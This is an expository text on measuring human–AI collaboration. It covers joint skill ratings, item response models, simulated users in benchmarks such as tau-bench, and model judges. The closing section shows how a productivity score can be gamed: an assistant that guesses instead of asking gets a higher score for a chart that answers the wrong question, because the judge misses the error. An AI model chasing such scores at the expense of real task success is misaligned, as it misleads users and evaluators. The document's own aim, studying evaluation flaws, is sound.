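A session's score depends on the skill of both the user and the assistant, so an assistant looks better if more skilled users test it. In the perturbation test, researchers assign users to two assistants at random, so that neither gets more skilled users on average. In a small trial, one assistant can still get better users by chance. Outside experiments, people choose their own assistants, so one may attract more skilled users than the other.

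Suppose assistant X scores 5 points lower than assistant Y with any given user, and professional analysts score 15 points higher than students with either assistant. If analysts test X and students test Y, X will score 10 points higher than Y. More sessions from the same two groups would only make the wrong result look more certain.

### Rating both partners at once

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, adapt a method from online multiplayer games, which estimates each player's skill from the results of teams. They write the score of a session as

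y = s_A + s_H + ε

where s_A is the agent's skill, s_H is the human's and ε is noise. Each skill starts as an estimate with a variance, which expresses how uncertain it is. After a session, the method compares the actual score with the sum of the two estimates and divides the difference in proportion to the variances:

- change in the agent's estimate = (y − m_A − m_H) × v_A / (v_A + v_H + β²)
- change in the person's estimate = (y − m_A − m_H) × v_H / (v_A + v_H + β²)

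Here the m's are the estimates, the v's are their variances and β² is the variance of the noise. Suppose that a session scores 85 when the estimates add up to only 70. The method has 15 points to explain:

| | Estimate before | Variance | Share of the 15 points | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 40 | 25 | 25/150, or 2.5 | 42.5 |
| Person | 30 | 100 | 100/150, or 10 | 40 |
| Noise | | 25 | 25/150, or 2.5 | |

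The person's estimate moves four times as far because it was four times as uncertain. Both variances then shrink, to about 21 for the agent and 33 for the person, so the next unexpected result will move the estimates less.

The session also links the two estimates, because it measured only their sum. If the agent is better than 42.5, the person is probably worse than 40. Suppose the same person then works with a second agent, which also starts with an estimate of 40 and a variance of 25. The method predicts a score of 80, but the session scores 70. The second agent's estimate falls by 3 points and the person's by 4. The first agent's estimate rises by 2, although that agent took no part, because its earlier score of 85 is more impressive if the person is weaker.

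Agents must share users for their contributions to be compared. If only accountants use X and only lawyers use Y, adding 10 points to X's estimated contribution and subtracting 10 from every accountant's leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so we couldn't tell which agent is better however many sessions we had. An indirect link is enough, for example if some accountants and some lawyers have also used a third agent.

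### What the ratings showed

Shao and colleagues recruited 93 freelance workers in the United States and paid them $20 a task. The workers completed 386 sessions on 165 tasks from their own occupations, producing files such as spreadsheets and slide decks. Each session used one of five agents, chosen at random. Two model judges scored the results from 0 to 100. An agent's rating is its estimated skill minus three standard deviations, so that an agent can't rank highly after a few lucky sessions.

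| | Rating with people | Alone on the same tasks | SWE-bench Verified | GDPval | SciCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | 76.7 | | | | |
| Claude Code | 74.8 | 77.2 | 71.4 | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Codex | 71.3 | 78.0 | 72.8 | 49.7 | 54.6 |
| Manus | 71.2 | | | | |
| Gemini CLI | 69.6 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 40.3 | 56.1 |

GDPval consists of professional work tasks, and SciCode consists of scientific programming problems. Shao and colleagues stress that Codex leads when agents work alone, while Claude Code leads when they work with people. Codex beats Claude Code on all four solo tests, but Gemini CLI has the top score on two of them, including the one that uses the same tasks as the joint ranking. The solo tests therefore disagree on which agent is best, so the joint ranking doesn't overturn an agreed solo ranking. Still, it puts Claude Code ahead of Codex and Gemini CLI, which both beat it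 alone on the same tasks, although only 2.3 points separate the three solo scores. Claude Cowork runs on the same model as Claude Code but has a graphical interface, so its higher rating suggests that the interface matters too.

The ratings are less certain than the model's estimates suggest. When Shao and colleagues redrew the sessions at random 10,000 times and recalculated the ratings, Claude Cowork came first in only 71% of the draws. That figure is safer than the model's probability of more than 99.9% that Claude Cowork is better than Claude Code. The model's standard deviations are about 0.15 points, from some 77 sessions per agent, which is possible only if chance moves a score by no more than a point or two. That is implausible because the equation has no term for task difficulty, so everything that makes one task harder than another is counted as noise.

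All five agents date from early 2026 and newer models perform better, so the ranking is now of little use to a buyer. The method can be reused. Shao and colleagues released the session records and rating code in August 2026, when COLM, a language-modelling conference, accepted the paper.

### Which users do well

Shao and colleagues also compared each joint product with what the same agent made alone. The joint product beat the agent's solo work 74% of the time for workers in the top quarter by estimated skill, and 27% of the time for those in the bottom quarter.

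Some of that gap is an artefact, because the same session scores determined both the wins and who was in the top quarter. If all workers were equally skilled and each had four sessions with a 50% chance of winning each one, sorting them by wins would still give the top quarter a win rate of 81% and the bottom quarter 19%. Shao and colleagues sorted by estimated skill, which is not quite the same as wins, so luck probably accounts for less of the gap in their data. A fair test would estimate skill from some sessions and count wins in others.

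There is better evidence that workers differ in skill, because some of it was collected before the sessions. Workers who had said they were familiar with language models tended to have higher skill estimates (correlation 0.30). Most attitudes in the survey had no clear relation to skill.

Workers' behaviour during the sessions predicted a little of the result. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) uses 11 observable behaviours, such as stating the goal, naming the audience and questioning weak reasoning, as signs of skill with AI. PYMNTS's *Classrooms Turn AI Into a Lesson in Collaboration* reports that Anthropic looked for them in 9,830 conversations from one week in January. The index records only whether each behaviour occurred, so it can't show whether the behaviours help.

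In CollabSkill, the number of these behaviours in a session had a correlation of 0.26 with the session's score, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. The number of user turns had a correlation of 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Naming the audience had the strongest correlation of any single behaviour (0.35), and sessions that included it scored 84.7 on average, against 68.1 for the rest. Naming the audience may not have caused this difference, since careful workers probably do many things well and some tasks call for a named audience more than others.

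The users' behaviours also depend partly on the assistant. Workers showed an average of 6 of the 11 behaviours with Claude Cowork, more than with any other agent. They told the agent how to behave in 60% of Cowork sessions and in 39% to 49% of sessions with the other agents. An assistant that draws out clearer instructions deserves some of the credit for them, but counting user behaviours credits only the user.

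### Ability alone and ability with AI

CollabSkill's human term has a more basic ambiguity. An accountant might score well because they use the agent well, or because they know accounting and would have scored well without it. Shao and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because they never tested the workers alone.

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, can, because their 667 participants answered some questions alone and others with an AI. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form,

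probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Riedl and Weidmann estimate two abilities for each person, θ (theta) for working alone and κ (kappa, unrelated to the measures of agreement with that name) for working with AI. In this invented example, two people face a question with a difficulty of 1:

| | θ | κ | Correct alone | Correct with AI |
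|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| Person 2 | 0 | 2 | 27% | 73% |

A test that each took alone would rate these two people as equals. Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that the real data supported separate abilities, since a model with both predicted answers better than a model with one, by about five times the standard error of the difference.

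Riedl and Weidmann's study used the same subjects and the same two models as ChatBench. Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?* reports that people alone got about 56% of questions right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for ability and question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people's accuracy rose by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. Less able people gained the most, but more able people still did best overall.

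Riedl and Weidmann found that theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or thinks, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. Some participants showed little of this ability in their prompts, writing "Help me answer this question" without including the question. Others told the model that they were bad at mathematics and wanted an explanation fit for a 12-year-old. Each person's perspective-taking also varied from moment to moment, and the quality of the AI's answers varied with it.

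This fits the ChatBench finding that many failures began when the user left out a crucial fact. But nobody assigned people to take the AI's perspective, so the link could come from something else, such as general care with writing. Riedl and Rosas also state that people with no theory of mind get no benefit from AI. Their estimate is close to zero (−0.07), but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, which is too wide to rule out a substantial benefit.

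The design includes two models, so it provides a lot of information about people but little about assistants. CollabSkill has the same weakness. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang et al., 2026) warns that item response models can distort claims about AI systems when the set of systems is small.

### Partners who suit each other

Adding two skills together assumes that a better assistant is better for everyone. It may not be. In this invented example, assistant X asks many questions and assistant Y starts work at once:

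| | With X | With Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Experienced user | 70 | 90 | 80 |
| Average | 75 | 75 | |

An additive model rates the assistants as equal. It predicts 70 for the new user and 80 for the experienced one with either assistant. Each prediction is off by 10 points, and the model treats these errors as noise. A company that relied on it might give everyone the same assistant and average 75, when matching assistants to users would give 85. The ratings would also depend on who did the testing, although the method was supposed to remove differences between testers. For example, Y would be rated higher if the sample had a larger share of experienced users.

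Psychologists who study pairs of people have a model that allows for this. Kenny (1998), in *Social Relations Modeling Information*, describes three effects: what a person tends to do with everyone, what a partner tends to draw out of everyone, and what is particular to the two of them. Applied to an assistant, this adds one term:

y = s_A + s_H + g_AH + ε

where g_AH is how much better or worse this pair does than the two skills predict. In the example, g is +10 for the new user with X and −10 for the same user with Y.

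Kenny notes that separating the effect of a particular pair from noise takes repeated measurements. If a pair works together only once and does unusually well, the result could be due to a good match or to chance. CollabSkill's 93 workers and five agents could form 465 pairs, but there were only 386 sessions, so most pairs can't have worked together twice. Riedl and Rosas make a similar point about the data from Riedl and Weidmann, noting that the effect of the pair can't be estimated at all with a single AI partner.

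Repeated sessions add a difficulty because users learn. An assistant that keeps notes on its user may also suit them better by the fifth session than in the first. Researchers would therefore have to vary the order in which people use the assistants, and report how g changes over time as well as its average.

### What one instruction changes

Session ratings credit the user with a single number, although one remark may have rescued the work while ten others changed nothing. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Tasks to Turns*, try to measure individual instructions. They take the state of a task just before an instruction (A) and at a later checkpoint, after the agent has acted on it (B). They restore the conversation and files at each point and let an agent finish the task without further help, using the same model, budget and stopping rules. Then they calculate

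- change in quality: ΔQ = Q_B − Q_A
- ratio of remaining work: R = T_B / T_A
- the same ratio on a log scale: E = log₂ R

where Q is the final quality and T is the number of tokens used from that point to the end. An E of −1 means that the remaining work has halved, and +1 that it has doubled.

In the 14-turn version of session B, the analyst explained at turn 9 what "active" meant, and the assistant redrew the chart at turn 10. Suppose an agent starting from the state before turn 9 ends with a chart scoring 30 after 4,000 tokens, while one starting after turn 10 ends with a chart scoring 80 after 1,000 tokens. Then ΔQ is 50, R is 0.25 and E is −2.

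Wang and colleagues applied this method to 85 sessions by real users, on coding and writing tasks, and obtained 506 valid comparisons. Final quality was the same from both points in 409 comparisons, higher from the later point in 49, and lower from it in 48. Ties were common partly because the scoring was coarse, since a program that passed its tests got full marks even if it was clumsy.

Among the 409 ties, the later point needed over 20% fewer tokens in 112 cases and over 20% more in 128. Equal quality can hide different amounts of remaining work, as Wang and colleagues infer from this, but chance could explain many of these cases. When they ran the agent three times from the same state in a check on code repairs, the range covering 90% of the differences between runs extended to a factor of nearly three, so a single difference of 20% is little evidence that the remaining work differs.

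Reading the transcript cannot replace the reruns. Four model judges saw the full conversation and predicted whether the remaining work would fall, stay about the same or rise. The best judge was right 53% of the time, averaged over four sets of archived or simulated sessions, compared with 58% for always guessing the most common outcome in each set.

The comparison does not estimate the instruction's causal effect, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The agent works between the two points, so some of the remaining work disappears because the agent has done it. In the example, redrawing the chart might have taken 3,500 tokens. The route through turn 9 would then have used 4,500 tokens in total and saved none, although T alone would suggest a saving of 3,000. It still produced a much better chart.

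An experiment could isolate the instruction's effect by adding another run from A, in which the agent does the same amount of work after a neutral message such as "continue". The average difference between that run and the one with the real instruction, over repeated trials, would estimate what the instruction contributed.

### Whether the user adds anything

All these methods assume there is a human contribution to measure. A sceptic could argue that a capable agent does better without the user, so developers should focus on what it can do alone.

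CollabSkill gives this some support. Adding a professional made almost no difference on average. Joint sessions averaged 78.6, while the three agents that also worked alone averaged between 77.2 and 79.4 on the same tasks. The weakest quarter of workers usually did worse than the agent. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Wang and colleagues found that guidance from a simulated user roughly doubled the total tokens used on short code repairs, from 16,770 to 34,160.

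CollabSkill's ratings can't show whether users add anything to the agent's work, because taking 10 points from every person's rating and adding them to every agent's would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. A high human rating means only that one worker did better than another. Showing that users add something requires a baseline in which the agent works alone.

Riedl and Rosas use such a baseline to argue that users do more than pass on the AI's answers. People did clearly better with the AI than without it, even on questions it couldn't solve alone. Those who gained more on these questions also tended to gain more on the ones the AI could solve (a correlation of 0.80), which is hard to explain if they were only copying. However, it's not entirely clear what counts as a question the AI "couldn't solve alone", because ChatBench showed that a model's solo accuracy depends on whether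 it may answer freely.

Practice may also improve joint results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses earlier experiments and finds tentative evidence that people and AI did better together when people were told afterwards whether they had been right. When the AI explained its advice, the combination outperformed the better of the two working alone if people got this feedback, but did worse if they didn't. Most experiments gave people little chance to learn, so their averages may understate what experienced users can do with AI.

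Putting the AI in charge does not always help either. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams in assessing research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) found that teams did better with AI as an assistant than as the leader, but no better than teams without AI.

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "without the user." CollabSkill's tasks include a full written description and all the necessary files, so the agent working alone already has most of what a user could tell it. The analyst's chart has no such description. In Collaborative Gym, the autonomous agent had only the user's opening request, and most users preferred what they had produced jointly with an agent.

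Researchers can separate the two situations by running the agent alone twice, once from the user's first message and once from a complete brief. Here are invented averages for the analyst's task:

| | Quality of the chart |
|---|---|
| Agent alone, from the first message | 55 |
| Agent alone, from a complete brief | 80 |
| User and agent together | 82 |

The user's knowledge of what the chart should show adds 25 points here, and everything else they do in the session adds 2. If the joint score were 76 instead, the user would do better to answer the agent's questions until the brief was complete and then let the agent work alone. But an analyst who writes the complete brief after the session may include things they learned only from seeing the drafts, in which case some of the 25 points came from working together.

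## Who does the scoring: users, simulated users and model judges

Sessions with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have language models play the user, rate the session, or both. CollabSkill paid people to work with the agents but had model judges score the products, while *ACCORD* had a language model play the user. A mistake in either job can spoil the result, even if the other is done well. For example, a simulated user who volunteers every detail makes the assistant's work easier, and a lenient judge gives a bad session a good score.

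### How tau-bench does both jobs

*τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task it plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent has to learn this from the conversation, look up her order and follow the shop's rules. The simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its work in the database, and sends a stop signal when the conversation is over.

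A fixed rule does the rating:

reward = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database matches the correct one exactly, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Each is 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues worded each instruction so that only one final database would be correct. The rule is fast and unaffected by the agent's tone, but it checks little of the process. An agent that returns the bottle without asking for the confirmation the shop requires still gets full marks.

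A simulated customer can also repeat the same task without remembering it, so researchers can measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimated chance that *k* runs all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 runs has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run, but only about 25% in all of eight runs.

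The telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) give the simulated customer a simulated phone, and the agent has to explain how to fix it, for instance by turning off airplane mode. Agents succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to guide the customer than when they controlled everything themselves. The simulated customer made at least one mistake in 40% of the shop conversations and a critical one in 12%. For telecom the figures were 16% and 6%, because the phone's recorded state left the simulator less to make up.

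These checks test whether the simulator follows its instructions. In a similar check in *VitaBench* (2025), two annotators gave the simulated user an average of 9.48 out of 10 for keeping to the information it had. But real customers misread things, forget details and lose patience, so a simulator can follow its script perfectly and still be a poor substitute for them.

### Putting people in the simulator's place

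Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 tasks of *τ-bench*, with three sessions per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

The User-Sim Index averages six scores from 0 to 100, each measuring how closely a simulator matches people. The "People" column below shows how closely separate groups of people matched each other.

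| Part | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Information pattern | how much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | questions, doubts and challenges | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Error reaction | frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
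| Ratings | answers to a survey about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| Outcomes | the agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| **Index** | average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator. The first four parts are themselves averages of simple counts, each scored as

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the human one. For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The match is 100 × 2 × 1 / 30, or about 7. The ratings part is 100 minus the average difference between the model's survey answers and people's, as a percentage of each scale. For the outcomes part, Zhou and colleagues group tasks by difficulty, find the gap between the agent's success with the simulator and with people in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 100.

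The simulators were more polite and less accusatory than people, and gave more information early on. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed little more than a name and a postcode, was unsure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong airline booking. The person objected bluntly and repeatedly, while GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip.

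Such cooperation raises the agent's measured success rate. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of sessions with people, but did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. It succeeded less often with each of four models trained specially to imitate people than with people themselves. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions, since they also scored poorly on the index.

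The "error reaction" score counts certain words in all of the user's messages, whether or not the agent had just made an error. For example, a customer who writes "instead" when choosing a different colour counts as changing approach. DeepSeek's score of 87.6 therefore doesn't show that it responds to errors as people do.

The overall index can also mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's outcomes as closely as one group of people matched another (91.9), but it ranked 28th of 31 on the index because its behavior was so different from theirs. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) found that a simulator can also seem more human while matching human outcomes less well. It used 483 of the human sessions, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time, to compare ways of giving a simulator a personality. With GPT 5.4 Mini playing the user, one method made simulated users much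 harder for a model judge to tell from real ones, but missed the human success rate by 22 percentage points. Without an added personality, the same model missed it by only 9 points, although the judge could nearly always identify it as simulated.

Telling a model to act more like a person doesn't reliably help either. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models weren't consistently better simulators, so there is little reason to assume the next generation will close the gap by itself.

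### Whose behaviour the simulator represents

The choice of simulator can change a benchmark score as much as a new version of the agent might. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two developers who use different simulators therefore can't compare their results directly.

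They also had people in four countries do 18 of the tasks. For the American participants they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English:

| | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard, aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
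| Vernacular, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The difference between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, though the last group had only 22 people. Participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria showed no statistically significant differences from the Americans of the same age.

The tasks came in equal numbers from six levels of difficulty, at which simulated users had succeeded 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time, so the simulated average was 50% by design. That was very close to the real success rate for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of the vernacular. A developer who saw only the simulated score could not tell that the agent served vernacular speakers worse.

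Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. American participants succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at the tasks where simulated users had always failed, and on 39.0% where simulated users had succeeded 60% of the time. Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers sorted the tasks using just five simulated runs of each. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Some of the tasks that always failed would probably have gone better in a second set of simulated runs, and with only three tasks at each level, a few such cases would affect the comparison.

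The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with humans, and blamed the user for 40.0% and 62.2% respectively. Someone improving an agent from simulated logs would concentrate on its execution, although many real failures begin with a customer who misunderstood or left something out.

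### Simulators built from real conversations

Simulators do better when they draw on records of real users. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on mathematics problems or documents. GPT-4o then simulated the same users, either from a plain task description or with a profile drawn from the user's own conversation. A profile might record which concepts a student struggled with, how long their messages were and how they gave feedback.

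GPT-4o also rated the simulated sessions, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's. They averaged each assistant's ratings by difficulty level for tutoring and by document type for writing, which gave 27 pairs of averages per task. Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about $0.10, compared with $5.33 for a person's tutoring session and $6.50 for a person's writing session.

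That is good enough for a rough ranking of assistants, but a judge could score every assistant two points too high without lowering the correlation. People also rated all the writing assistants about equally except two weak ones from the Phi-3 family, so much of the correlation for documents may come from recognising those two, which is easier than telling apart two good assistants.

Results for individuals were much less accurate. Using the same writing tasks, Kantharuban and Mueller compared the document each person produced with one from a simulator imitating that person. On a scale from 1 to 10, the scores differed by 2.2 to 3.6 points on average with their own method and by 4.9 to 6.1 with an older one. Documents by two different people doing the same task differed by only 0.9 to 1.5 points.

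A simulator copied from past conversations might also fail when an assistant behaves in a new way. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a test of this at Google. People shopped for clothes with one of two assistants, chosen at random. One was helpful, and the other misread keywords and had a deliberately poor search function. The researchers then built three simulated shoppers. One had only general instructions, one saw examples of similar human conversations as it went along, and one was a model trained on the transcripts.

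The simulated shopper given only instructions stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two grew frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as people had, even though their examples came only from conversations with the good assistant. So a simulator can learn something about human impatience and apply it in an unfamiliar situation. But a program trained to tell simulated conversations from human ones still recognised nearly all the simulated ones. The result also covers only shopping, and it is easier to provoke a shopper's irritation at bad suggestions than an analyst's suspicion that a total is too high.

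### Models as judges

A product is easier for a model judge to rate than an experience, because the judge can be given the whole product. In *SimulatorArena*, GPT-4o's ratings of finished documents had a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings. That correlation was calculated from group averages, in which errors on individual documents partly cancel out, so it is stronger evidence for using the judge to compare assistants than for trusting any one score.

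Models tend to rate experiences too highly. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the people who had talked to the agent. The model's average rating was 1.11 points higher than theirs on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. But the model rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so subtracting a fixed amount from every rating wouldn't fix the problem.

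Model judges are also limited by what the record contains. For *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 50 professionals from 40 occupations for 115 hours as they used Claude and other AI tools on problems from their own work. Two annotators labelled what happened to the AI's output in 692 cases. The professionals used it unchanged in 65.9%, modified it in 19.1% and rejected it in 15.0%.

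Much of people's response to the AI's output happened outside the chat. In one session, Claude produced a floor plan and the architect rebuilt it in design software, keeping the layout of the zones but correcting the lobby. The chat shows only a request and a completed plan. Models that saw only the chat were worse at recognising rejections than models that watched the video. Even with the video, the figures may leave out suggestions that people simply forgot, because the labelling guide reserves "reject" for outputs that people explicitly rejected.

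The recordings also allow measures of timing. Burstiness describes whether people turn to the AI at regular intervals or in clusters:

B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap between interactions and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Four gaps of 10 minutes give −1, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 37 minutes give about 0.2. In burstier sessions, people tended to work alone for longer before turning to the AI (a correlation of 0.35). A second measure, branching, counts how often the work splits into parallel activities, relative to the number of links between actions. More branching went with slightly lower satisfaction (−0.24). Working in parallel may take extra effort to coordinate, but harder problems could also cause both.

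Hayati and colleagues then asked models to watch each step of the work and predict how satisfied the professional was, from 1 to 5. The correlation with the real ratings was 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is close to useless, and 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, which they tested on fewer steps to save money. GPT-6 Astra could somewhat tell good steps from bad ones, but not well enough to replace asking the person.

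It is hard to test how well models predict people's ratings because most of the ratings are high. People gave 54.9% of the steps a 5 and another 29.7% a 4. A program that always answered 5 would be off by only 0.68 points on average, less than any of the models, so a low average error is no evidence of judgement here. Correlation is a better guide, but only 23 of the 435 ratings were a 1 or a 2, and those are the cases a developer most needs a judge to find. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely separated the worst steps from the best, predicting an average of 4.83 for steps that people had rated 1 and 4.95 for steps they had rated 5.

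A fairer test would need more bad sessions. *ConvApparel* offers a way to get them because it includes both a good and a bad assistant, and its participants also reported their satisfaction and frustration for every turn. A judge that can't tell which assistant a person used would be of little use for detecting subtler differences.

### What people can and can't rate

Human ratings are the usual standard for checking a model judge, but they need checking too. For labels such as "adopted" and "rejected", the basic check is to have two people label the same cases independently. Raw agreement can look impressive when one label is common. Suppose two annotators ignored the recordings and assigned labels at random in the proportions found in *KOLAB*. They would agree 49% of the time (0.659² + 0.191² + 0.150²). If two real annotators agreed on 80% of cases, the same correction for chance as in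 PARADISE would give

κ = (0.80 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.61

Researchers should report this figure for each label as well as overall, since annotators may agree on nearly every adoption and hardly any rejections.

When two people rate their own experiences differently, that doesn't make either of them unreliable, because they had different conversations and expectations. *SimulatorArena* compared 186 pairs of people who had separately written a document on the same topic with the same assistant. In 41.9% of the pairs, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point out of 10. In 35.3% of pairs in the tutoring task, only one person reached the correct answer. Researchers can ask several people to score the same document and discuss their differences, but only one person has each experience, so a more precise average requires more users. If ratings have a standard deviation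 of 1.5 points, an average over 9 users has a standard error of 0.5, and reducing this to 0.15 takes 100 users.

People are also poor judges of some things. Users' satisfaction often doesn't reflect the effort a session took, and METR's developers were wrong about whether AI had made them faster. Users can find it just as hard to tell whether a task succeeded. Human customers called the task a success in 70.6% of the sessions that the database rule in *τ-bench* scored 0, and judged it failed or only partly done in 33% of those the rule scored 1.

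Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a failure of the rule. That is reasonable, because the rule gives the same mark to a completed request and a correct refusal, and some of the benchmark's answers are known to be faulty. But customers couldn't check the result against the correct database, so some may have believed a polite message confirming an incorrect refund. Since neither score is sufficient alone, a careful evaluator would read a sample of the sessions where the two differ.

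Human data can also depend on a model judge in ways that are easy to miss. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 screen the human sessions and remove those where the participant had played the role badly. GPT-5 agreed moderately well with one of the researchers on 51 sessions that both had labelled (κ = 0.6), but it rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject confused or careless customers, the remaining participants were less confused or careless than real customers, and the gap between simulators and people may be wider than the index indicates.

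### What a simulated session can measure

A simulated user is most trustworthy when the measure depends on the assistant's behaviour and the user's part can follow a script.

| Measure | Is a simulated user enough? |
|---|---|
| Consistency over repeated runs | yes, for that simulator's way of behaving |
| Whether the assistant uses an answer or keeps a correction | yes, if a script fixes what the user says |
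| Ranking of assistants by task success | provisionally, with a check on people |
| Whether the assistant asks for what is missing | only if strict rules control what the user reveals |
| The user's effort | no |
| Whether users notice errors and object | no |
| When users give up, and how satisfied they are | no |

To rank assistants, Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing them broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Using several simulators helps show that a result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but it can't replace testing with people, because simulators have many quirks in common.

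Problem framing is an intermediate case. Suppose a simulated analyst's first message asks for a chart of "customers who bought something this month" instead of "active customers". An assistant that would have asked what "active" meant and one that would have guessed now produce the same chart. The simulator has removed the difference the test was meant to find, so running more sessions won't help. *ACCORD* avoids this by letting its simulated user reveal a preference only under set conditions. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) makes simulated users deliberately uncooperative and checks that they still supply everything the agent needs. Both designs test whether an assistant can cope with a particular difficulty, but they can't measure how often real users will cause it.

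Simulated users distort measures of effort even more. In *SimulatorArena*, people wrote roughly 120 words in a tutoring session (7.8 messages of 15.5 words). GPT-4o, simulating the user, wrote about 510 words with a plain instruction and about 190 with a user profile. On document tasks, even the simulator with a profile wrote nearly twice as much as people did. A productivity score based on tokens would therefore penalize the assistant for the simulator's wordiness. Correcting the length wouldn't be enough, because a model doesn't get tired from reading and checking as people do.

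Recovery has the same problem at its first two steps, noticing an error and pointing it out. A simulator's instructions may contain the correct answer, which lets it catch errors a person would miss, but it may also politely accept errors a person would reject. Because these mistakes shift the detection rate in opposite directions, researchers can't tell whether a simulated rate is too high or too low. A simulated user can still deliver a scripted complaint to test whether the assistant corrects the error and keeps it corrected, but researchers have to plant errors in conversations with real people to find out whether they would complain.

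## How collaboration scores can be gamed

In session C, a third version of the analyst's task, nobody complains. The assistant again assumes that "active" means logged in, draws one tidy chart and stops. The analyst doesn't notice the mistake and leaves satisfied. The analyst wrote 100 tokens and the assistant 600, so the cost is 100 + 0.5 × 600 = 400. A model judge that sees only the request and the chart gives it 78. With the same task averages as before, the productivity formula gives:

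| | Session A: assistant asks first | Session C: assistant guesses, nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, according to the judge | 80 | 78 |
| Cost | 800 | 400 |
| z(Q) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| z(C) | −1.2 | −1.6 |
| Productivity | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Session C gets the higher score even though its chart answers the wrong question. A judge who knew the analyst meant purchases might have given the chart 20, which would have made productivity −5.0 + 1.6 = −3.4.

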